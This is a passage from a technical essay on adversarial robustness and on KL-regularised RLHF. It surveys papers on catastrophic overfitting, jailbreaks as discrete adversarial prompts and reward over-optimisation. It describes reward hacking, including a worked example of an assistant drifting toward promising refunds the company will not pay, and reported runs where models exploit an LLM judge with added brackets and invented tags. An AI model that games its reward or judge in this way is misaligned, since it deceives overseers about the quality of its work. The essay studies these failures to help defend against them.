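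A more serious failure, called *catastrophic overfitting*, occurs when builders save time by taking one large step instead of many small ones. This approach, the fast gradient sign method, relies on the loss rising linearly from the clean input. Training can then make the loss low where the step lands but high at points in between. Accuracy against the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy, while accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to nearly zero, often within one pass through the data.

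Teymourian and colleagues tested a model after such a collapse by varying the size of the attack's single step. Its accuracy was high at a step of 6/255 of the pixel range but dropped sharply at a smaller step of 2/255. The model had adapted to the size of change the attack usually made and remained vulnerable to other sizes.

One proposed warning sign is a drop in agreement between the slope of the loss at the start of the step and the slope at the end. The two slopes point in the same direction if the loss is nearly straight and diverge if it has begun to bend. Comparing them adds almost no computation, because the training loop already calculates the first slope and gets the second with little extra work when it updates the model. In one run, the agreement began to fall at batch 3,775, while accuracy under the two kinds of attack separated visibly only around batch 3,825.

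Their training method, SORA, uses a similar comparison to set the maximum step for the next batch, then draws a random step below it for each colour value of each pixel. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one network on two image sets. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Single-step method | Medical images, clean | Medical images, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
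|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 36.5 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM, which adds more random noise | 74.9 | 1.9 | 49.4 | 15.5 |
| AAER, which penalises abnormal altered inputs | 81.4 | 1.9 | 48.3 | 17.2 |
| SORA | 84.9 | 35.5 | 57.3 | 18.6 |

Teymourian and colleagues used one configuration per method across all datasets. This fits their aim of avoiding extensive tuning, but it may understate how well the competing methods can perform on a particular dataset. They searched for better settings on the medical images and report that any settings that worked there caused a significant loss elsewhere. On ImageNet-100, SORA has only a small advantage under attack and still fails on four out of five attacked images.

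The failure can't be detected from clean accuracy. When Teymourian and colleagues ran SORA on the medical images without its step adjustment, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45.6 to 17.2 per cent, while clean accuracy rose from 84.7 to 89.9 per cent.

### Wasted distance

Even a search with many steps can stop at the wrong peak, as it did for the closure model at θ = 0.48. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by using a large θ. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a θ large enough for a neural network keeps the altered inputs so close to the originals that the training is almost ordinary. The paper instead looks for ways to improve the search at smaller values of θ, where it can't be exact.

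An adversary that searches separately for each altered input can waste part of its budget. In one example, separate searches for higher loss move the inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1) to (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00), respectively. The squared distances add up to 36.6. If the inputs swapped destinations, the adversary would produce the same two altered points, with the same losses, for a total of 28.0.

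The *Monge gap* is the average squared distance wasted in this way. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the adversary falls short of its best possible result by at least θ times the gap, and that the best attack has no gap. This is consistent with the earlier derivation, because treating each example separately wastes distance only when some searches miss their highest peak.

The first remedy, multi-start particle ascent, combines the results of separate searches. After some ascent steps, it pools all the altered inputs in a batch. It then matches each original input with the pooled point that has the highest loss minus penalty for that input, and continues the ascent from there. The second remedy trains a separate network to produce the attacks. This network computes a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the input, and the gradient of that function gives the altered input. A theorem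 guarantees that no other way of pairing the original inputs with the same altered inputs would give a smaller total squared distance.

They tested both on CIFAR-10, starting from a network already trained on clean images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. AutoAttack could change each image by a straight-line distance of at most 0.5. The new photographs come from CIFAR-10.1, a later set showing the same kinds of objects.

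| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | New photographs | Corrupted images | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.2 | 87.1 | 81.9 | not reported |
| Hard limit, multi-step search | 90.1 | 50.3 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 1 |
| Penalty, separate searches | 90.1 | 48.9 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 2.0 |
| Penalty, shared searches | 91.4 | 54.5 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 5.5 |
| Penalty, convex network | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 6.1 |

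The two new methods withstood attacks best and lost less clean accuracy than the older robust methods. But training against deliberate pixel changes did not prepare the network for the natural shift in the new photographs, where ordinary training still beat every robust method by more than four points.

The evidence that wasted distance explains the gains is weaker. The separate searches had a Monge gap of 0.0008. With θ at 30, that gap accounts for a shortfall of only 0.024 in the adversary's objective, although the true shortfall may be larger. WFR, a sampling method, had a gap seven times as large but did slightly better than the separate searches under AutoAttack.

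The shared searches also used 30 climbing steps instead of 20 and a different step size, and either change could have strengthened the attack. It is unclear how often the search for one photograph could benefit from using another's altered version, since two different photographs are usually much more than 0.5 apart.

Sharing searches is more plausible when inputs have few dimensions and lie close together. In another experiment, the adversary changed the mass and length of a pole that a controller had to balance on a moving cart. The controller trained against the convex network kept the pole up longest in every environment tested, including some outside the range of the training data. The controller trained with shared searches came second.

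### Prompts instead of pixels

The best-known adversarial inputs for language models are *jailbreaks*, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes as prompts that a user designs to elicit objectionable content. The worst-case formula still applies, with prompts in place of images, but the inner search is much harder because text is discrete.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. If the list has 50,000 entries, there are about 2 × 10³¹ ways to replace any five tokens in a 100-token prompt. Training can't try them all, and the slope of the loss is a poor guide to which ones to try. The model turns each token into a vector, and the slope describes how the loss changes when that vector moves slightly, but there is usually no token at the new position. Suppose the loss changes by z − 2z² when a vector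 moves a distance z in some direction. The slope at the start is positive, and a move of 0.25 would raise the loss by 0.125. But if the nearest token in that direction is at z = 1, switching to it lowers the loss by 1.

Developers can let the adversary change the embedding vectors freely, which makes the gradient useful again. However, the altered vectors do not correspond to any text a user could type, so a model trained to resist them may still be vulnerable to some attacks that users can carry out.

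Deciding which changes to allow is also harder for text than for images. A small shift in every pixel leaves a photograph's subject unchanged, but adding the word "not" can reverse a request, and a complete rewording can preserve its meaning. An attacker also doesn't need to stay close to an existing prompt. The loss depends on a judgement about whether a long reply is objectionable, and an automated judge can be wrong. Robey measured how often each of six automatic classifiers disagreed with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and responses.

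These difficulties slow down the defender more than the attacker, who needs only one prompt that works. In Robey's 2024 tests, one automated method found a working prompt in an average of 34 seconds, at a cost of about three cents, though these figures will differ for newer models. At 34 seconds per attack, finding one for each of 10,000 training prompts would take about 94 hours on a single machine, and the builder would have to repeat the search as the model changed.

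## Penalising departure from a reference policy

Searching for harmful inputs takes a lot of computation. A less demanding safeguard is to keep a language model close to an earlier version whose behaviour the developer already knows. This protects mainly against errors in the reward, not against hostile users. The reward model in RLHF only approximates what people want, and a language model can score highly by exploiting errors in that approximation, which researchers call *reward hacking* or *reward over-optimisation*.

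The usual training objective subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy:

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy (normally the model as it stood before this stage of training), r is the measured reward and β is the KL coefficient. For a single prompt, the actions are the possible replies. The policy that maximises the objective is

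π(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)]

and the objective then equals β log Z. The proof is the one for the multiplier rule with the signs reversed, because here the agent tilts its own behaviour towards high reward.

As in the multiplier rule, any reply that has zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability. A real language model has too many possible replies for anyone to calculate Z, so developers move towards this policy through many small training steps.

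### The adversary behind the penalty

Although no adversary appears in the objective, maximising it is equivalent to hedging against one who alters the reward. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee showed this for single decisions in 2014, and Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, give a fuller account that covers sequences of decisions. (They write the strength of the penalty as 1/β, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty.)

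Suppose the adversary subtracts Δ(a) from the reward of each action a, where a negative Δ(a) raises the reward. For every policy and every choice of Δ,

E_π[Δ] ≤ β KL(π‖π_ref) + β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)]

This follows from the closed form of the multiplier rule, with −Δ as the utility and β in place of θ. Now limit the adversary to alterations that satisfy

E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1

The last term is then zero or less, so no permitted alteration lowers the agent's average reward by more than the penalty, β KL(π‖π_ref). The adversary can achieve exactly that reduction by choosing Δ(a) = β log[π(a)/π_ref(a)]. This choice lowers the reward of every action the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of every action it takes less often. The penalised objective is therefore the agent's average reward in the worst permitted case. This equivalence between a penalty on one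 quantity and a worst case over another is an example of convex duality.

Under any permitted alteration, the agent's average reward is at least its average measured reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref). A larger β permits more alterations but usually lowers this guaranteed minimum.

The limit on the adversary implies that the average of Δ under the reference policy is at most zero, so the guarantee covers only rewards that rate the reference policy at least as highly as the measured reward does. The adversary can lower the reward of one action only by raising that of another. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. If a reward model overrates some of the reference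 policy's actions and underrates none, the guarantee does not cover its error at any β.

### A hedge smaller than the error

Suppose a company's support assistant has two possible replies to a complaint. The safe reply explains the refund rules, and the odd reply promises money the company will not pay. The reference policy gives the safe reply 99 per cent of the time and the odd one 1 per cent of the time. The reward model correctly scores the safe reply at 1, but it scores the odd one at 3 when its true value is −5.

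| | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of odd replies | 1% | 7% | 97% |
| Average measured reward | 1.02 | 1.14 | 2.94 |
| Average true reward | 0.94 | 0.58 | −4.81 |
| Penalised objective | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| Worst permitted fall in the odd reply's reward | – | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Accompanying rise in the safe reply's reward | – | 0.06 | 0.86 |

At β = 1, the agent hedges against a fall of 1.9 in the odd reply's reward, but the true error is 8. At β = 0.25, it hedges against a fall of only 1.1, although it now gives the odd reply almost every time. In both cases the true reward is below the penalised objective, which would be impossible if the error were a permitted one.

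Raising β does not make this error permissible, because the safe reply's reward has no compensating change. Even with unlimited compensation, the adversary could lower the reward of an action with reference probability q by at most β log(1/q), which is 4.6β for the odd reply.

The inequality above gives a weaker bound that covers every error. If the error is the measured reward minus the true one, the average true reward is at least

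penalised objective − β log E_ref[exp(error/β)]

At β = 1, this comes to 1.06 − 3.43 = −2.37. The true average of 0.58 satisfies the bound, but a company would learn little from it.

### When the reference policy is uniform

Reinforcement learning researchers often add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. If the reference policy gives each of n actions the same probability, KL(π‖π_ref) equals log n minus the entropy of π. Since log n is constant, a bonus of β times the entropy leads to the same policy as a penalty of β times the KL divergence from uniform choice.

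Dropping the constant changes the guarantee, because the adversary's limit becomes Σ exp(Δ/β) ≤ 1. With two actions, even leaving the reward unchanged breaks this limit, since the sum is 2. Every permitted alteration must raise the reward of every action, so the guarantee offers little protection. Brekelmans and colleagues trace two puzzling claims by Eysenbach and Levine (2021) to the missing constant. The claims are that entropy-regularised agents are not robust to the reward they trained on, and that a stronger bonus can reduce robustness. Neither claim holds when the analysis includes the uniform reference policy.

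For a language model, a uniform reference policy would produce gibberish. It would also protect the support assistant less, because the odd reply would start at a probability of 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent. At β = 1, the agent would then give it 88 per cent of the time. The protection in the earlier example comes largely from the low probability the reference policy gives the odd reply.

### Setting the KL coefficient

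In the two-reply example, the company would do best not to train at all. Usually training also improves something, and the developer has to choose a β that gains the improvement without too much of the error. Suppose the reference policy gives a plain reply 90 per cent of the time, a more helpful reply 9.9 per cent and the odd reply 0.1 per cent. Their measured rewards are 1, 2 and 3. The first two are correct, but the true value of the odd reply is −5.

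| β | Share of odd replies | Relative entropy | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.1% | 0 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.08 | 1.24 | 1.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.9% | 0.29 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 6.6% | 0.85 | 1.67 | 1.14 |
| 0.25 | 32% | 2.67 | 2.22 | −0.34 |

The true reward peaks near β = 0.56 and then collapses, while the measured reward keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the measured reward would not see the collapse.

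Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used the gold model to label training data for a smaller proxy reward model, then trained a policy against the proxy and scored the result with the gold model. The set-up is artificial, but it lets researchers measure the true reward throughout training, and later work has relied on it.

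In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the proxy with the gold model to find out where the proxy goes wrong. They classed a reply produced during training as supported if the proxy's training data would support every token in its position. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91 per cent of comparisons between supported replies, but on only 58.10 per cent for unsupported replies, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Unsupported replies also became more common as training went on.

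This helps explain why β is hard to set. The KL penalty depends on distance from the reference policy, but the region where the reward model is accurate may extend further in some directions than in others. A β large enough to stop the policy from leaving the region in one direction can keep it from reaching good replies in another. Dai and colleagues instead assign the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leave the values of supported ones unchanged. When they compared this method with KL penalties of several strengths, the gold reward kept rising under their method at distances from the initial model where it had already begun to fall under the penalties. The method needs a good estimate of which tokens the data support, and it does not correct errors on supported replies, which still made up about a quarter of the comparisons.

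Whatever the method, the developer needs evidence from outside the training loop. The simplest procedure is to validate several values of β, as for θ, and have people or a stronger model judge samples from each. The judges must see enough samples to catch rare failures, such as the odd reply in the example, which appears about once in 50 samples at β = 0.6.

### Rare errors and imitated behaviour

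An agent can greatly inflate its measured reward while its relative entropy from the reference policy stays small. Suppose the reward model's error on replies from the reference policy exceeds x with probability 1/x³, the same heavy-tailed pattern as the repair bills earlier. An agent can then shift 1 per cent of its replies to those with errors above 1,000, which raises its measured reward by about 15 with a relative entropy of only 0.15. Choosing replies with errors above a million instead raises it by about 15,000 with a relative entropy of 0.36. The other 99 per cent of its replies are as good as before, so the extra reward reflects no improvement.

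In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this result. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high measured reward with very little relative entropy from the reference policy, but are no more useful than it. Weakening the penalty does raise true quality when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so the heavy-tailed result is more of a concern for other sources of reward than for those models. That result also explains why the bound for general errors can fail completely, since the bound's last term is infinite for heavy-tailed errors at every β.

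Another weakness is that developers usually want the agent to stay close to what a trusted person would do, but the reference policy is only a model trained to imitate such people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argued in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this difference can make the penalty ineffective. In a situation unlike its training data, a careful imitator is uncertain what a person would do, so it assigns some probability to many actions that no person would take. Suppose a trusted person would take some action one time in a billion, but the imitator estimates one in a hundred. An agent that is certain to take the action then incurs a penalty of 4.6β, instead of the 20.7β it would incur under the person's true probability.

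An agent that benefits from such uncertainty also has a reason to seek unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as their theory describes, but they found related behaviour when they fine-tuned a language model. They propose a reference policy that permits only what the trusted person might plausibly do. This requires the system to recognise when it does not know.

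### Other ways to measure departure

One way to address the problem of rare errors is to use chi-squared divergence instead, as with the repair bills. In the heavy-tailed example, moving 1 per cent of replies to those with errors above 1,000 produces a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000, for the same gain of 15.

The best policy under a chi-squared penalty is also less extreme. As long as no probability turns negative, it is

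π(a) = π_ref(a) × [1 + (r(a) − E_ref[r])/β]

so an action's probability rises in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. With the two replies from the support assistant, the agent gives the odd one 3 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 9 per cent at β = 0.25. Its true average is 0.82 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. The agent still moves in the wrong direction, and a small enough β would still make the odd reply dominant. Since the same β means something different under each penalty, a fair comparison has to tune them separately.

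For agents that act over many steps, researchers can also penalise departures in the states an agent visits instead of the actions it takes. Suppose a van driver turns off the usual road once and then drives normally. A penalty on actions would count only that turn, even if the driver spent the rest of the day in places the reference policy never reaches. A penalty on states would count all of that time. Cassidy Laidlaw and others found in 2024 that penalties on states often worked better.

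Both kinds of penalty depend on a good reference policy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested the state version on four simulated tasks with flawed rewards and weak reference policies. In one task, an agent controls self-driving cars on a motorway and is rewarded for the average speed of traffic, which it can raise by blocking a slip road so that other vehicles never join.

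Their alternative keeps the flawed reward but adds a learned correction. It repeats these steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Ask for preferences between what this agent does and what the reference policy does.
3. Adjust the correction to fit the preferences, mainly by lowering the reward of behaviour that the original reward wrongly ranked higher.

The reference policy now provides a contrast, and the agent is free to move away from it. The method outperformed the state penalty on all four tasks, and it still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. Unlike the penalty, it needs new preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated these preferences from the true reward and ran only three training runs per setting. They also found that in an insulin-dosing task, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse.

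### A pessimistic reward model

The adversary implied by the KL penalty can lower one reward only by raising another, and knows nothing about which rewards are in doubt. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, replace it with an adversary that the preference data constrain directly. (This is a different group from the one behind KLDPO.) Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to make the following sum as small as possible:

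(score of the best of 64 replies − score of the reference policy's replies) + weight × error on the preference data

The reward model itself picks the best of the 64 replies. The bracketed expression pushes the model to lower its score for whichever reply it currently scores highest, and the last term keeps it consistent with people's stated preferences. If the data contained no comparisons involving the odd reply, this adversary could lower the reply's score from 3 to −5 without raising anything else.

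Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarising Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter model. A larger language model judged how often each policy's summaries were better than human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Relative entropy from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
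| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The ordinary reward model is useless without a penalty. With the pessimistic reward model, the policy moves far from the reference policy and still writes good summaries, so a large departure is not harmful in itself. But the best result without a penalty is barely better than the ordinary method's result with one. χPO, a method based on chi-squared divergence, scored 39.2 per cent in the same test. PET's advantage was clearer in a second task, writing positive film reviews, where it scored 98.3, against 92.8 for χPO and 91.8 for ordinary training with the KL penalty.

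PET's policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any best-of-64 policy that the preference data cover. The guarantee assumes that one of the candidate reward models is exactly right, and its bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. For rewards between −5 and 5, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is uninformative without more than five million preference pairs, even under the most favourable assumptions. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

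### Training without the penalty

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty when a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a system for training language models to solve mathematical problems through long chains of reasoning. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and −1 if it does not. *DAPO* removes the penalty on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn this kind of reasoning.

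A 32-billion-parameter model trained with the system scored 50 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30 per cent for a basic version of the same training method. *DAPO* attributes this gain to five other changes, which it adds one at a time. The largest gain, 8 points, came from skipping problems that the model always solved or always failed. *DAPO* does not test the removal of the penalty separately, so the result shows that training can succeed without the penalty, but not that removing it helped.

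*DAPO* still limits how fast the policy changes. Training stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 28 per cent since the model generated the current batch. This limits the change within each batch but not the total change over training, since twenty successive rises of 28 per cent would multiply a probability by 139.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Their own experiments show how much depends on the source of the reward. They also test a replacement, *gradient regularisation*, which penalises the squared length of the gradient, the vector that describes how the average reward responds to each parameter. At each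 training step, the method works as follows:

1. Generate replies and compute the gradient of the average reward.
2. Move the parameters slightly along that gradient and compute it again on the same replies.
3. Use the difference between the two gradients to estimate which changes would make the gradient shorter.
4. Update the parameters to raise the reward while also shortening the gradient.

The penalty steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the parameters makes a large difference to the reward. The argument is that similar replies should be about equally good, so a reward that differs sharply between them is probably wrong. The second gradient adds little to the training time. In one experiment, it lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

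The table gives win rates against reference replies for the general instructions and the share of correct answers for school mathematics. The models had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

| Task | Source of reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| School mathematics | Rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
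| School mathematics | Rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| School mathematics | Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| School mathematics | Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty made no difference or did harm when the reward was rule-based, which supports the decision to drop it there. But when a language model acted as judge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent without the penalty. Models in these runs had learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Before removing the penalty because others have done so in mathematics, developers should therefore check whether the reward comes from a rule or from a judge that the model can exploit.

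Ackermann and colleagues also examined *reference resets*, in which the developer periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. Resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, and no fixed β did as well. In theory, resets should offer no protection. If each round reached its best policy, the tilts would multiply, so four rounds at β = 1 would lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.25, and the support assistant would give the odd reply 97 per cent of the time. Real training does not reach the best policy in each round, and the path it takes seems to matter. Late in each round, the gradient became shorter and the reward model's predictions became more accurate.

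The case for gradient regularisation is still incomplete. The theory covers continuous actions with normally distributed noise, not text. In the test on general instructions, the same model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so any bias it had would favour policies that learned it.

The method also can't detect an error in the reward where the reward is flat, because the gradient there is zero. For the support assistant with two replies, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the odd reply, so it is zero whether the assistant always gives the safe reply or always gives the odd one. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could encourage reward hacking when the reward has this kind of error, though they did not see this happen.

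## Measuring the robustness gained and the ordinary performance lost

Developers usually describe a robust classifier with two figures, its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under one kind of attack. These don't tell a user what an ordinary classifier would have achieved, or what happens if the attack takes another form. A more useful report has four parts:

1. Ordinary performance.
2. Performance under the worst case that the builder assumed.
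3. Performance under harms outside that assumption.
4. The same three figures for the best non-robust alternative.

For the vans, the valley route is the robust choice and the pass is the alternative. Suppose the builder allowed for disruption on the pass rising to 0.33 but did not consider floods. A flood makes the valley route worth −20 for the day and does not affect the pass.

| Conditions | Valley | Pass |
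|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Disruption at 0.33 (the assumed worst case) | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Floods on one morning in five | 0.6 | 7.0 |

The company needs the last row to see that protection against snow increased its exposure to floods, and the last column to see how much ordinary performance it lost by adding that protection.

A robust system should be compared with the best system available for the job, not just with the same system without its protection. For the census and traffic data discussed earlier, the best system was often a tree model trained in the ordinary way.

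### What robust image classifiers give up

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides the missing comparison for clean accuracy. It covers all 186 adversarially trained classifiers in RobustBench, a public catalogue of models tested with AutoAttack. There are two attack settings for CIFAR-10 and one each for CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) and ImageNet (1,000 classes of larger ones). In three settings, the attacker may change every colour value by up to a fixed fraction of its range. In the other, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images may be at most 0.5.

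Bunzel compares each robust model with several ordinary ones. Some come from public leaderboards, and others have the same architecture as the robust model or a similar one. The losses in the table are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of robust models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
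| Average clean accuracy (%) | 87.5 | 91.8 | 66.6 | 73.1 |
| Average robust accuracy (%) | 53.4 | 76.4 | 32.1 | 46.7 |
| Loss against the best ordinary model | 12.0 | 7.7 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| Loss against the best up to the same year | 11.9 | 7.7 | 29.4 | 17.8 |
| Loss against the median of the top ten | 11.8 | 7.5 | 27.2 | 16.7 |
| Loss against the median ordinary model | 11.4 | 7.1 | 24.3 | 9.5 |
| Loss against the same or a similar architecture | 7.6 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
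| Loss against exactly the same architecture | 7.9 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 8.5 |

The comparisons by architecture give the closest estimate of the loss in ordinary performance from adversarial training itself, at 3.5 to 17.5 points. A company that is free to use any ordinary classifier gives up more by choosing an adversarially trained one, as the comparison with the best model shows.

Bunzel finds exact matches for only 90 models, substitutes a related architecture for another 94, and has no match for two. The substitutes seem to cause an error on CIFAR-100. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13 per cent, reported as 20.21 points below its substitute, which would put the substitute at 95.34 per cent. But that is the substitute's listed accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the main ordinary networks that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-100 score only 80.75 and 72.92 per cent. The average loss of 17.5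 points is therefore probably too high. The figure of 14.0 is safer, although it covers only ten models.

Some of the figure captions are also wrong. One gives 64 per cent as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the tables and text give 93.6 per cent for the most robust model.

Other features of the comparison may understate the loss in ordinary performance. About a quarter of the robust models in the two 8/255 settings used extra training data. For ImageNet, the matched ordinary networks were trained with an older recipe, though a better one exists. Bunzel recommends training robust and ordinary versions of each network under the same conditions, which would show whether the loss is understated.

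The averages include many old models, so the results for the strongest models are more useful to a buyer. The next table shows the most robust model in each setting. The last column is the share of images an attacker would have to alter before the robust model made fewer mistakes than the best ordinary one. This share is calculated as if the ordinary model fails on every altered image, which was nearly true in the earlier CIFAR-10 test.

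| Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary model | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 5.9 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 | 4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 21.0 | 32% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 12.2 | 16% |

For the first row, the calculation is 5.9/(5.9 + 75.3). If a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share falls from 7 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Bunzel does not combine the two accuracies into one score, because the weights would hide the trade-off. A company that has estimates of how often attacks occur and how much harm they do can choose the weights itself.

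The loss of ordinary performance has shrunk. On ImageNet, the average robust model was 25 points behind the best ordinary model in 2019 and about 14 points behind in 2024. The newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, so VanillaBench doesn't show whether later methods have narrowed the gap further.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual change was enough to fool the classifier. Weakening the attack on those images during training hardly affected robust accuracy, while weakening it on the other images badly reduced it. Choosing a suitable attack strength for the images near the boundary also raised clean accuracy. Their full method adds a second training term, and they report a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than 14 recent methods. They tested networks no larger than WideResNet-28-10,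 whereas the most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench is a WideResNet-94-16, so the results don't show that the method would beat the strongest models. But they do suggest that standard adversarial training sacrifices some clean accuracy unnecessarily.

### Whether accuracy has to fall

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. To apply this to the vans, suppose the pass is closed on half of all mornings. A warden's report, recorded as +1 for closed and −1 for open, is right 95 per cent of the time. Each of 10,000 roadside sensors also gives a normally distributed reading, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 if the pass is closed or −0.03 if it is open.

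One sensor is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right on 99.9 per cent of mornings. An attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 can't disguise the warden's report, but can make the sensors on a closed morning look exactly like those on an open one. The sign of their average is then right only 0.1 per cent of the time.

Consider an attacked morning when the pass is closed and the warden correctly reports it. The classifier sees the same pattern as on an untouched morning when the pass is open and the warden is wrong. It can't tell these cases apart, so it can be right about the attacked morning only by being wrong about the untouched one. The warden is right 95 per cent of the time and wrong 5 per cent of the time, a ratio of 19 to 1. Each percentage point of clean error can therefore buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy.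 In general,

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

where δ is the clean error rate and p is the reliability of the feature that the attacker cannot reverse. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent can have at most 76 per cent. A classifier that listens only to the warden scores 95 per cent on both. More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows all the probabilities exactly.

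In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits. With more examples, the robust models had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary ones.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images don't have the structure that forces this loss. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value. In CIFAR-10, training images from different classes were always at least 0.212 apart, while a standard attack moves an image by at most 0.031. They found similar gaps for handwritten digits, house numbers and a subset of ImageNet, after setting aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

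If the same gap held for every possible image, a classifier could assign each image to the class with the nearest possible member and never be wrong. An attack of size 0.031 would leave an image at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the two classes overlap because the readings are normally distributed.

This argument shows that a robust and accurate classifier could exist, but not that anyone can train one. The nearest-member classifier needs to know every possible image in each class, while a builder has only a sample of them. Distinct images with randomly assigned labels would also have some gap between the classes, but nobody could learn from them how to label new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy over the whole distribution.

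A later inequality helps to reconcile the two positions. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, starts from the fact that if an attack can change a classifier's answer on some input, at least one of the two answers must be wrong. It follows that

clean error + error under attack ≥ share of inputs on which an attack can change the answer

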